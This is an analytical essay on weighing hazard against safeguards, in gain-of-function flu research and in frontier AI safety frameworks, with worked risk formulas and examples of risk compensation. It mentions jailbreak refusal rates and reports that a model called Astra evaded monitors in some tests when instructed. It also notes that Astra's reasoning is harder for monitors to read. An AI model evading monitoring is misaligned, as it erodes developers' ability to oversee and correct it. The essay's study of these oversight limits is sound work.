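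Most of the missing data concerned people. Gryphon found that human error was the main source of risk. In its model, a worker was roughly 30 times more likely to respond wrongly to an airflow alarm than an exhaust fan was to fail and trigger it. Its researchers found only one set of human-error measurements from a biological setting, on animal bites to veterinary technicians, and otherwise borrowed rates from industries such as nuclear power and aerospace. This matters for Fouchier's factor of ten because human error limits how much better equipment can reduce the risk.

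*Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (Casagrande, 2016) describes risk as the product of three terms: the probability of an infection, the probability that the outbreak escapes local control, and the consequences of a global outbreak. If the same laboratory handles a natural strain and a modified one, the probability of infection is usually about the same for both, so it cancels out when their risks are compared and need not be estimated. In a later presentation, Casagrande gave the example of a seasonal flu strain altered so that existing immunity no longer recognises it. An outbreak would be two to three times as likely to escape local control as one of the unaltered strain and could cause ten times as many deaths, making the risk 20 to 30 times as high.

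That result measures how much the hazard changes when the controls stay the same. It can justify stricter precautions for the modified strain, but it cannot show whether the total risk is acceptable, because 30 times a tiny risk may still be tiny. Casagrande thought much of the disagreement came from different views about how much risk was acceptable.

In Gryphon's model, work on pandemic flu at containment level 3 carries about a tenth (0.07 to 0.15) of the infection risk of work on seasonal flu at level 2. A similar reduction from ordinary level 3 to sealed cabinets is therefore not absurd, but Gryphon's comparison covers a different step and two different viruses, and it depends on the borrowed error rates.

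Gryphon Scientific also multiplied protective factors together in its models, as Fouchier had, but according to its *Detailed Descriptions of the Fault Tree Analyses*, it did so along one accident path at a time. This lets an analyst leave out an alarm's protective factor on the path where the worker ignores the alarm.

A December 2015 draft of Gryphon Scientific's report did attempt an absolute figure. Klotz (2015), in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report*, quotes the draft as saying that the firm knew of no infections in about 100 flu laboratories over 20 years. The draft assumed that three had gone unreported and estimated that the 100 laboratories together would cause one pandemic every 750 to 5,000 years. Three infections in 2,000 laboratory-years is also the upper limit that the 3/n rule gives when none are observed, so the assumption was cautious if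 the record was complete. Klotz doubted that it was, because a worker who catches seasonal flu in the laboratory would probably think they caught it from someone outside.

The draft put the chance that an infection with seasonal flu leads to a pandemic at about 0.4%, which is a twelfth of Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest figure and more than 100 times Fouchier's highest. Klotz used this figure and Gryphon's relative infection rate for work on SARS to estimate the risk from a ferret-adapted bird flu at 1 in 5.6 million per laboratory-year. That is about 6,000 times Fouchier's highest estimate but well below the range calculated with credit only for sealed cabinets. Klotz thought this estimate was about 50 times too low, arguing that Gryphon had added an unnecessary step between the first infection and a pandemic. Multiplying it by 50 gives about 1 in 110,000, close to the bottom of that range,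 though the agreement may be a coincidence.

Later work has added cases without settling the infection rate. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Supplementary material for “Human error in high-biocontainment labs”* (2019) describes an attempt to estimate undetected and unreported infections from incident reports to the National Institutes of Health. It warns that reporting had been sporadic and that many incidents were probably missing. A 2024 review by Blacksell and colleagues, which Wain-Hobson discusses in *Lab Acquired Infections*, collected laboratory infections and escapes worldwide from 2000 to 2021. Calculating a rate from such cases requires knowing how many laboratory-years they cover, and Ritterson and Casagrande say that even the number of high-containment laboratories in the United States is unknown. They called for a national database of incidents and near misses, like the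 one American aviation set up after a 1974 crash. Before that crash, an airline had warned its own pilots of the danger, but the warning had not reached other airlines.

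## How AI developers and regulators pair danger thresholds with safeguard requirements

Before releasing a frontier AI model, a developer has to decide whether the safeguards are good enough for what the model can do. Many developers have published frameworks for this decision, usually built from rules such as "if a model can do this, we will protect it like that". Each rule sets one threshold for a hazard indicator and another for a control indicator. Checking that the two thresholds match also requires a risk tolerance, the level of residual risk that an assessor or society has decided not to exceed.

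Campos and colleagues treat these three quantities as linked, so that "setting any two parameters determines the third". In their fictional example, a developer whose model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, must maintain level 3 on a published scale of computer security. This is meant to keep the chance of economic damage on the scale of $500 million below 1% a year.

### What happens when the hazard doubles

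Let L be the highest acceptable number of attacks on that scale per year, and h the number that would happen each year if the model had no safeguards. The largest share of attacks that the safeguards can let through is

q = L / h

Suppose L is 0.01 (one attack in 100 years) and h is 0.2 (one in five years). Then q can be at most 5%. If a new model doubles h to 0.4, the safeguards can let through only 2.5%. The developer also needs more evidence. By the 3/n rule, it takes about 120 trials without a failure to support a claim of 2.5%, compared with 60 for 5%.

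The same formula can be solved for any of the three quantities.

| Fixed quantities | What follows |
|---|---|
| Tolerance of 0.01 attacks a year, hazard of 0.4 | Safeguards can let through at most 2.5% |
| Tolerance of 0.01 attacks a year, safeguards that let through 5% | The hazard can be at most 0.2 attacks a year |
| Hazard of 0.4 attacks a year, safeguards that let through 5% | The developer is accepting 0.02 attacks a year |

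Campos and colleagues think the middle row often describes AI developers. Few safeguards exist for the most serious risks, so a developer can stay within its tolerance mainly by limiting what its models can do. The last row applies to a developer that releases a model without stating a tolerance. The developer has still accepted a level of risk, but outsiders would have to work it out.

A hazard indicator is usually a test score, and doubling the score need not double the hazard. Experts might estimate that a model scoring 30% would enable 0.05 attacks a year and one scoring 60% would enable 0.4. The hazard would rise eightfold, so to keep the number of attacks that get through at 0.01 a year, the share that safeguards could let through would fall from 20% to 2.5%. Campos and colleagues suggest surveying experts to establish such links. For example, experts could say which tasks a model would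 have to complete before it raised a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large American company by ten percentage points. They acknowledge that these links remain difficult to quantify.

Control indicators need a similar conversion. Suppose the indicator is the number of hours it takes to defeat the safeguards. If half of the remaining attackers give up every ten hours, the safeguards must hold for 43 hours to stop 95% of them and 53 hours to stop 97.5%. If instead the share still trying after t hours is 1/t, the safeguards must hold for 20 hours to stop 95% and 40 hours to stop 97.5%. A developer therefore needs some idea of how long attackers will persist to set this threshold.

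The tolerance also has to cover every kind of harm. Campos and colleagues compare it to a budget that a developer divides among different capabilities. If the developer in the example reserved half of its budget for other kinds of harm, L would fall to 0.005 and the safeguards could let through at most 1.25% of attacks.

Campos and colleagues think a developer that cannot meet the required control threshold should pause development until it can. They also think regulators should set the risk tolerance, as they do in aviation, and that developers should state their own until regulators do.

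### What the frameworks require

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets High and Critical thresholds for biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and Critical if it creates a kind of threat with no ready precedent. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help.

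OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it also needs them during development. Staff record the two kinds of evidence separately. The Capabilities Report gives the results of the hazard tests, which should use a version of the model that almost never refuses. The Safeguards Report lists the ways severe harm could happen, the protections against each and how well they work, and includes an assessment of the residual risk. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, considers both reports and the risk from other companies' models, then makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership.

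Under OpenAI's framework, safeguards are good enough if they "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The framework requires staff to set an efficacy threshold for each safeguard but gives no general figure. It puts a number on how bad a severe harm would be but not on the acceptable probability of one, so a reader cannot calculate how good the safeguards need to be. OpenAI promises to publish its capability results and its reasons for releasing a model, so the public receives a combined judgement in words rather than numbers.

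The biology tests for GPT-6 Astra show why refusals matter when a test score triggers safeguards. One test asks 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge, and OpenAI treats a score of 80% as a sign that a model may be High in biology. The system card reports that Astra scored 63%, or 90% when refusals were counted as correct answers. These percentages correspond to 38 correct answers and 16 refusals. If Astra would have done as well on the refused questions as on the other 44, its score would have been about 86%, still above the threshold. Across the four tests of this kind, the raw scores crossed two thresholds and the adjusted scores crossed three. OpenAI treated the model as High in biology as a precaution.

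*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the frameworks of 12 companies. The table shows OpenAI's rule beside those of three of the other companies.

| Framework | What triggers safeguards | What counts as enough |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 | High or Critical capability | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
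| Anthropic, version 2.2 | A series of capability thresholds | At level 3, realistic attackers are highly unlikely to get consistent help that greatly increases their ability to cause a catastrophe; at level 4, not defined |
| Google DeepMind | A "critical capability level" in each area | Named security levels to prevent theft of the model; against misuse, measures that the company "may" take |
| Meta | Capabilities that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario | Risk falls to "moderate" levels |

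Google DeepMind gives reasons for its security levels. For example, it calls for stronger protection of models that a thief could use to build more powerful ones. But it sets no explicit limit on acceptable risk from models that act against their developers' intentions, because it considers its thresholds for that danger exploratory.

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0, which introduced documents called Risk Reports. According to Semafor, the new version also dropped the company's pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, so some of the commitments that Stelling and colleagues assessed are no longer in force.

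Some of these promises now have legal consequences. Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models can demonstrate compliance by signing a Code of Practice. According to Stelling and colleagues, signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified risk management criteria. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. What counts as a violation remains unclear, and vague commitments, such as a statement that a company "may consider" pausing, would be hard to violate.

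In May, OpenAI (2026) published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document explaining how its practices meet the European and Californian requirements. It has sections on risk tiers, safety measures and deciding whether a risk is acceptable, which makes it closer to the three-way scheme than a capability threshold alone. The tiers cover harmful manipulation and loss of control as well as cyberattacks and weapons. OpenAI had removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework a year earlier because persuasion did not fit that document's definition of severe harm.

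### How the frameworks score

Stelling and colleagues work for SaferAI, which produced most of Campos and colleagues' scheme. They turned that scheme into 65 weighted criteria and scored each framework on each criterion, from 0% for no mention to 100% for the highest possible standard. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest, at 8%, and the median was 18%. A framework that combined the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54%.

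The scores for indicators and thresholds vary widely between criteria.

| What the framework should contain | Highest score | Lower scores |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard thresholds described in words | 50% (Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta) | Google DeepMind 25% |
| A way to track dangers outside the company | 50% (Google DeepMind) | Ten of 12 at 10% or less |
| Security thresholds described in words | 90% (G42) | OpenAI 10% |
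| Thresholds for misuse safeguards described in words | 75% (OpenAI) | Meta 10% |
| Thresholds for misuse safeguards in numbers | 10% or less | |
| Thresholds for evidence that a dangerous model will behave safely | 50% (OpenAI) | Eight of 12 at 0% |
| Reasons why the paired thresholds keep risk within the tolerance | 50% (Google DeepMind) | Six of 12 at 10% or less |
| A commitment to halt development if safeguards fall short | 50% (OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI) | The other eight at 25% or less |

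Companies describe some hazard thresholds and safeguards fairly well, but they seldom explain why a given safeguard is enough for a given hazard. No company expresses its risk tolerance as a probability combined with a severity. Without that figure, the formula has no value for L, and companies use words such as "sufficient" and "acceptable" instead. OpenAI comes closest to a numerical hazard threshold in AI self-improvement, where a model is Critical if it lets the company make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

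As an example of a measurable threshold for misuse safeguards, Stelling and colleagues suggest that fewer than 1% of jailbreaks should succeed. This would be easier to check than a requirement that safeguards be "sufficient", but unless the threshold also specified the attackers' skill and budget, a company could meet it by testing against weak ones.

The scores measure what companies promise in one document, not how safely they operate. A company with strong internal practices and a vague framework will score badly. Companies also get credit for making a commitment regardless of its quality, even if they set a capability threshold far too high. Comparing a company's frameworks over time may reveal more. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, which the company removed from the final version in August 2025. By then it had already released Grok 4, whose hacking ability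 exceeded the thresholds in the draft.

SaferAI also measured every company against a scheme of its own and helped write the framework of G42, which came third. The rankings depend on the method. Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind in SaferAI's assessment, but AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The lack of numerical tolerances is a more reliable finding because anyone can check it against the published texts.

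### OpenAI's decision to pause training

OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, that it could no longer rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical level. In that case, the Preparedness Framework required the company to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

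*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 framework, points out that OpenAI had not specified the safeguards for Critical models. OpenAI had said it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical, but Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that it was still rewriting it on 18 August.

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said that the Hugging Face break-in and the early results on Astra had both made stronger safeguards more urgent. The Astra results were evidence of danger, while the break-in was evidence of both danger and weak safeguards.

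OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks after the break-in, including part of Astra's, and then resumed smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It delayed larger training runs for future versions of Astra until it had set higher standards for isolating and monitoring them, and restarted the largest on 28 August. The conditions for restarting concerned safeguards, since nothing suggested that the models had become less capable.

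The delay was substantial but did not stop all development. Whether it complied with the framework depends on whether the new requirements amounted to a Critical standard. OpenAI described the measures it had added, such as network controls and stronger alignment training (training a model to act as its developers intend), but gave no test that outsiders could use to tell whether they were enough.

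### The decision to release Astra

On 1 September, OpenAI declared that Astra had reached the Critical level and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. It released the model two days later.

| Evidence | What it concerns | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Full marks on ExploitBench, a test of 41 known browser flaws | Danger | Astra may have learned about the flaws during training |
| More successful attacks than GPT-5.6 Sol on 20 recently disclosed flaws, and two unknown flaws found along the way | Danger | All the flaws were in one type of software |
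| A working attack that escaped a well-protected browser, and another that gained full control of an operating system | Danger | Experts directed the assessment |
| Refusal of 91.5% of requests in hacking-related jailbreak tests | Protection | Covers only the model's own refusals |
| Monitoring that can stop a task | Protection | In some tests, Astra evaded monitors when told to |
| Advanced hacking features limited to a small group of testers | Protection | Depends on choosing trustworthy people and securing their accounts |
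| No attempts to get around an automatic reviewer that had blocked an action | Danger or protection | Depends on whether training counts as a safeguard |

The evidence of danger is stronger than the evidence of protection, which has to support a claim about attacks that nobody has tried yet. A working attack on a well-protected browser proves that the model can produce one, and a flaw in the test rarely changes that. ExploitBench is an exception, because Astra failed to exploit one of the vulnerabilities it was given and succeeded by recalling a different one. OpenAI therefore built the test using only vulnerabilities disclosed after the end of Astra's training data.

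OpenAI published enough data to calculate one part of the change in risk, the effect of better refusals. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to refuse 41% of the jailbreak requests and Astra 8.5%, about a 4.8-fold improvement. If the hazard from misuse had grown fivefold, better refusals would have roughly cancelled out the growth, and any reduction in risk would have had to come from other safeguards. If the hazard had grown twentyfold, the risk after refusals would have been about four times as high. OpenAI's announcement does not estimate how much the hazard grew. OpenAI also used jailbreaks that tend to favour Astra, so the true improvement may be smaller than 4.8-fold.

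OpenAI reports that in a simulation using more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This result is harder to interpret because Astra's reasoning is also harder to monitor. If the monitor caught only half as large a share of Astra's misbehaviour as of Sol's, Astra would receive half as many flags even if it misbehaved just as often. Astra's good results on other behaviour tests make this unlikely to be the whole explanation, but the flag count alone cannot rule it out.

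Restricting access was probably the most important safeguard against expert misuse, because it reduces the number of people who can get the most dangerous help. OpenAI's standard version refuses advanced requests, such as those for code that demonstrates how to exploit a flaw. The decision was therefore more cautious than the phrase "released at the Critical level" suggests. But the risk could rise without any change to the model if OpenAI gave more people access.

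OpenAI has warned that the safeguards may interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026). It plans to reduce these interruptions, so its control indicators need to be measured again after each adjustment to the safeguards.

OpenAI published its evidence, the limits of some tests and its conclusion that the safeguards were sufficient, but no residual risk figure. An outsider can follow the reasoning without knowing whether OpenAI accepted a one in 100 or a one in 10,000 chance of severe harm a year.

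### Capability triggers, risk estimates and comparison with rivals

One approach is to set capability triggers in advance and require specific safeguards when a model reaches them. A test result is easier to check than a forecast of catastrophe, and the developer knows which safeguards to prepare before training ends and commercial pressure to release the model grows. Stelling and colleagues favour specifying safeguards in advance because outsiders can then judge them before the risk appears.

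A trigger is a crude measure of danger, though. If safeguards become compulsory at a score of 60%, models scoring 59% and 61% face very different rules even though they pose almost the same hazard. The danger can also change while the score stays the same, for example if criminals find better tools for using the model. OpenAI's triggers are also somewhat flexible, since its committee may consider all the evidence when deciding whether a model has reached one.

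Campos and colleagues would derive the triggers from an estimate of the total risk. A developer would then have to state how much risk it accepts, but could choose between limiting capability and improving safeguards. OpenAI's earlier framework also limited the risk itself. Fortune (2025) reported that under that framework OpenAI would not release a model with more than a "medium risk".

Critics can reasonably object that a combined estimate may rest on guesswork. If experts disagree by a factor of 100 about the hazard, a developer held to a limit of 1% a year can choose the estimate that lets it proceed. A single total also doesn't distinguish a mild hazard from a severe one with good safeguards. Campos and colleagues partly solve these problems by asking developers to record the risk both before and after safeguards. The uncertainty about the hazard remains, but readers can see how much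 the decision depends on it.

A third approach counts only the risk that a model adds to what other available models already make possible. Both OpenAI's framework and version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy allowed weaker safeguards on these grounds. If a rival has released an equally dangerous model without safeguards, attackers can use that one, and strict safeguards on a second model will prevent little harm. Anthropic's policy said that in such a case the added risk from its own model "would be small".

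To invoke the clause, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, conclude that weaker safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. It must also keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. These conditions limit how far standards can fall, but the clause does not require OpenAI to restore its safeguards if the rival improves its own.

Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk relative to competitors could let standards weaken across the industry. Suppose society would accept a 1% annual chance of a catastrophe from all AI models together, and each of ten developers adds 0.3 percentage points. Each developer could call its own contribution small, but the total would be about 3%. OpenAI's condition about overall risk does not prevent this unless all ten developers share one limit and count their combined risk against it.

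## How far concern should fall when controls improve

When engineers fit a better shutdown system, or an AI developer strengthens its safeguards, an assessor who was worried before should normally worry less. The simplest measure of concern is the assessor's estimate of the residual risk, R, and the formula R = h × q × c gives a first estimate of how far concern should fall. Some people think concern should depend on more than residual risk.

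### A worked example

Suppose that every accident has to get past one control, and that engineers make this control ten times less likely to fail. If k is its new failure probability divided by the old one, then

new risk ÷ old risk = k = 0.1

The estimate of the hazard stays where it was, since only q has changed.

Some harm usually reaches people by a route that the control does not cover. The filters on an AI company's servers, for example, do not stop someone who has stolen the model and runs it elsewhere. If a share b of the old risk bypasses the control, only the rest shrinks:

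new risk ÷ old risk = b + (1 − b) × k = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19

Risk that bypasses the control made up a tenth of the original total, but it makes up more than half of what remains after the tenfold improvement. Another tenfold improvement in the control would reduce the total only from 19% to about 11% of its original level, so the assessor should look next at the route that bypasses it.

The improvement may also turn out not to be real, perhaps because the test was too easy or because the live system differs from the one that passed. Let p be the probability that it is real, and suppose that otherwise the control is only as good as the old one. Then

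new risk ÷ old risk = p × [b + (1 − b) × k] + (1 − p) = 0.8 × 0.19 + 0.2 = 0.352

Finally, people may use the technology more. If use grows by a factor of m, and dangerous situations grow in proportion,

new risk ÷ old risk = m × {p × [b + (1 − b) × k] + (1 − p)} = 3 × 0.352 = 1.056

The risk is about 6% higher than before, even though the control is probably ten times better. The last formula simplifies to m × [1 − p(1 − b)(1 − k)], which makes it easy to change one input at a time.

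| Change to the example | Final risk, compared with the old risk |
|---|---|
| None | 106% |
| The control never fails (k = 0) | 84% |
| Nothing bypasses the control (b = 0) | 84% |
| Use doubles instead of tripling (m = 2) | 70% |
| The improvement is certainly real (p = 1) | 57% |

Doubt about whether the control has improved matters most here. The 106% is an average of an 80% chance that the risk has fallen to 57% of its old level and a 20% chance that it has tripled. If the owners could first find out whether the control had improved, and expanded only if it had, the expected risk would be 0.8 × 0.57 + 0.2 × 1, or about 66% of the old level.

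Whether to count the tripling in use depends on the decision. Someone deciding whether to use the technology once should look at the risk per use, which has fallen to 35% of its earlier level. A regulator with a limit on total harm should look at the total risk, which is 106% of its earlier level, but also consider that three times as much use probably brings more benefit.

### When the assessment itself may be wrong

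The 80% in the example covers doubt about one improvement. The calculation of the original risk might also contain a mistake, as Lipsitch and Inglesby warned in the flu dispute, and this limits how far any better control can reduce concern. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, express the problem as

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument in the safety report is sound. The report can give only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if its own reasoning is right.

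Suppose a report puts the probability of catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord and his co-authors assume a one in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. Multiplying these gives a one in a million chance of catastrophe from a flawed argument, so the total probability is about 1,000 times the report's figure.

The same arithmetic works against improvements. Say that a plant's safety report gives an accident probability of 1 in 10,000 a year. There is a 1% chance that the report is badly wrong, in which case the true figure is 1 in 100 a year. The overall probability is

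0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000199, or about 1 in 5,000 a year

A new control then cuts the report's figure tenfold, which gives

0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00011, or about 1 in 9,100 a year

The risk has fallen to 55% of its old level, not 10%. A control a thousand times better would lower it only to about 50%. This assumes the new control does nothing if the report is wrong, which may be too pessimistic. If the new control still halved the risk in that case, the total would fall to about 30%.

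Even careful arguments can be wrong. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all journals faced as much scrutiny as the top ones. They treat retractions as a lower bound on serious flaws, since many errors never lead to one. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying. Longer arguments are more likely to contain a mistake. A safety study for a particle collider at Brookhaven in New York used about 30 steps to conclude that the risk was below 2 in a billion a year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3%.

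Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in that study after the collider had run for five years. The study had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody would be around to observe the Earth's destruction. Their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower, at less than one in a trillion a year. A flawed argument can therefore still have a true conclusion, which is why the formula must include P(X | not A) as well as P(not A).

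The smaller an estimated probability is, the more it matters that the argument behind it could be wrong. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva would cause a black-hole disaster. Lowering that bound to 10⁻⁵⁰ should not change anyone's concern, because nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

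A second argument can help much more. If the plant's owners find another case for the same conclusion, also with a 1% chance of being wrong and for unrelated reasons, the chance that both are wrong is 1 in 10,000. The tenfold better control would then cut the total risk to about 11% of its old level. Physicists used this approach to assess whether black holes made at the Large Hadron Collider could be dangerous. They argued that such black holes would evaporate, and that any that didn't would probably keep an electric charge, which would make cosmic rays a fair test of their safety. They also argued that dangerous ones would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

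In general, an error could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower, as Ord and colleagues agree, but if a report puts the risk at one in a billion, almost any other answer is higher. A harder problem is that P(X | not A) is largely a guess. An assessor could keep their concern at any level by choosing a high enough value, whatever happened to the controls. Stating the value openly at least lets other people dispute it.

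### Whether better protection invites more danger

The tripling of use in the worked example was an assumption. Flood defences offer some evidence that use can grow when controls improve, because people may build on protected land that they would have avoided before. Geographers call this the levee effect.

In *Reversal of the levee effect towards sustainable floodplain management*, Ding, Lin and colleagues combined a national database of American levees with decades of yearly land-use maps to compare urban expansion before and after each levee was built. Expansion sped up by 62% on the protected land, compared with 29% in the surrounding counties.

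A town that expands 62% faster because of a levee ends up less than 62% larger than it would have been. Suppose a town covers 10 square kilometres of flood plain and grows by 0.2 square kilometres a year without a levee, or 0.324 with one. After 30 years it covers 19.7 square kilometres with the levee instead of 16, or 23% more. If the levee also makes floods ten times rarer, expected damage is about 12% of what it would have been without the levee. But each flood that gets through does 23% more damage, so c has risen while the accident rate has fallen.

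*Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains*, the research team's own account of the work, shows that urban expansion slowed in some counties after a levee was built. It also notes that the team measured urban expansion, not flood risk. Since the late 1970s, the overall effect of levees on urban expansion has weakened and then reversed, which Ding and colleagues attribute to laws that restrict building on flood plains. If they are right, a government can keep most of a levee's benefit by controlling building behind it.

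Road safety has the longest record of this kind. Traffic Safety and the Driver's *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991) gives a simple way to compare results:

actual change in safety = (1 + f) × expected change

The expected change is what engineers predict if nobody alters their behaviour. If f is 0, people behave as before. If f is −1, their response cancels the benefit, and if it is below −1, the measure backfires.

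| Measure | What researchers observed | Value of f |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory seat belts | Deaths fell about as much as expected | −0.1 to 0.2 |
| Studded tyres in Sweden | Drivers took a curve faster but kept a larger safety margin | Between −1 and 0 |
| Better acceleration | Drivers gave up 0.37 of an extra 0.50 seconds of safety margin | About −0.7 |
| Anti-lock brakes on Munich taxis | As many crashes as before, but less severe ones | Between −1 and 0 |
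| Painted pedestrian crossings | About twice as many people hit, relative to the number crossing | Below −1 |

The crossing study covered 400 painted and 400 unpainted crossings over five years. The chapter suggests that the paint gave pedestrians a sense of security that drivers' behaviour did not justify. But the authorities may have chosen the more dangerous crossings to paint. The taxi study is better evidence of a response to the safety measure itself, because the researchers assigned drivers at random to cars with and without the brakes.

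Later work on seat belts supports the low value. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that belted drivers would feel safer and take more risks, which should increase deaths among pedestrians and cyclists. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) found no significant support for this, although it also found that belts saved fewer lives than the US road safety agency had estimated. *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) extended the data to 2019. Laws that let the police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt were associated with 5 to 9% fewer deaths among people in vehicles. Most of the paper's analyses found no rise in deaths among people outside vehicles, but some did, mainly those that gave more weight to populous states, so a small increase in risk-taking remains possible.

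Systems that warn drivers of danger may have a larger effect on behaviour. Vertlib, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2023), in *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?*, matched every speeding ticket issued by the Israeli police in 2018 with the equipment on 2.6 million cars. Their results imply that models with warning systems received roughly 11 to 14% more tickets, after adjusting for distance driven and type of car. This association appeared only among models whose drivers also got many parking tickets. The data cannot show whether the systems changed how people drove or whether fast drivers buy better-equipped cars. Even a substantial change in driving need not cancel the safety benefit. Vertlib and colleagues cite a simulation in which such systems were almost 50% less effective than the ideal but still prevented 13 to 30% of crashes.

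The pattern may arise because drivers respond most when a safety measure lets them get something else they want. Better brakes and tyres let a driver go faster with the same safety margin, whereas a seat belt helps only after a crash has begun. An AI safeguard could resemble better brakes if it lets a developer release a more powerful model, or release it sooner, at a level of risk the developer already accepts.

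### Competition between AI developers

*Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) models companies competing to build risky technology, each of which can accept more risk in exchange for a more capable system. A safety breakthrough makes every level of performance safer, and each company then decides how much of that gain to keep as safety and how much to trade for better performance.

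Suppose a system at performance level 100 has a 10% chance of causing a disaster. A breakthrough cuts this to 5%, and a system at level 120 now has the old 10% risk. A company could stay at 100 and halve its risk. But if it expects its rivals to move to 120, it may follow them, and everyone will be back at 10%.

Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains that competition can erase the whole benefit in this way, but doesn't always. If going beyond level 100 is too expensive for anyone, the breakthrough does halve the risk. Oddly, this means safety research may help most when companies are careless, because they are already pushing performance as far as they can. More careful companies have room to speed up, and a small safety improvement may tempt them to.

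In the model, a breakthrough can also raise total risk, which is equivalent to an f below −1. Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice because it depends on restrictive assumptions. The team also acknowledges that the model omits the possibility that safety research itself makes higher performance affordable, in which case even careless companies would compensate somewhat.

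In a related model from *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023), developers divide their spending between safety, which determines the chance of disaster, and performance, which determines how well they compete. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that face a common risk of disaster. They can race indefinitely if the risk is low, but not if it is high. If that is right, a safeguard that made disaster look less likely could start a race that fear had prevented.

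None of these models measures f for real AI companies. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) comes a little closer by having people play a simplified race. Players responded to their opponent's last move, and those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. This supports the assumption that competition makes people take risks, but players in a game have much less to lose than a company or its neighbours.

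Real releases are hard to interpret for another reason. OpenAI released Astra with better refusals and much greater hacking ability than GPT-5.6 Sol. This is consistent with compensation, but OpenAI would probably have built a more capable model anyway. To estimate f, an assessor would need to know what OpenAI would have released without the better refusals.

### Lowering the hazard instead

Controls reduce q, but an owner can also reduce the hazard itself. The chemical engineer Trevor Kletz promoted this approach under the name "inherently safer design" and summed it up as "what you don't have, can't leak". A plant might store less of a toxic chemical, replace it with a less toxic one or run the process at a lower temperature.

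Plant A, which had one demand a year and controls that failed once in 10,000 demands, could cut its risk tenfold in either way.

| | Accidents with controls working | Accidents if the controls stop working |
|---|---|---|
| Plant A today | 1 in 10,000 years | 1 a year |
| Controls ten times better | 1 in 100,000 years | 1 a year |
| Demands ten times rarer | 1 in 100,000 years | 1 in 10 years |

The two improvements reduce R by the same amount, but only the reduction in demands still helps if poor maintenance disables the controls. It also takes less evidence to confirm, because an inspector can count demands within a few years, while confirming a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 trials without a failure.

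Road engineers rank their options in a similar order. *A Primer on Risk Compensation* (Masliah, 2018) reproduces a transport ministry's 1993 advice on dangerous objects beside a road. The first choice is to remove the object, then to move it further away, then to make it less harmful to hit, for example with a post that breaks off, and only then to shield it with a barrier. For rivers, researchers quoted by UC Davis suggest moving some levees back from the water or adding bypass channels, which lower the flood instead of holding it back.

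For an AI model, the biggest difference arises if someone steals the weights. Take the model that could help 80 of 100 people with a dangerous project but refuses 90% of requests, so that eight succeed. Compare it with a model that never refuses but is only able to help eight. If there is a 5% chance each year that thieves publish the weights and users train the refusals away, the expected number of successes is

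0.95 × 8 + 0.05 × 80 = 11.6 for the model that refuses

and still eight for the less capable one. Theft is a route that bypasses the control, so b in the update formula can be large even for a model whose refusals work very well.

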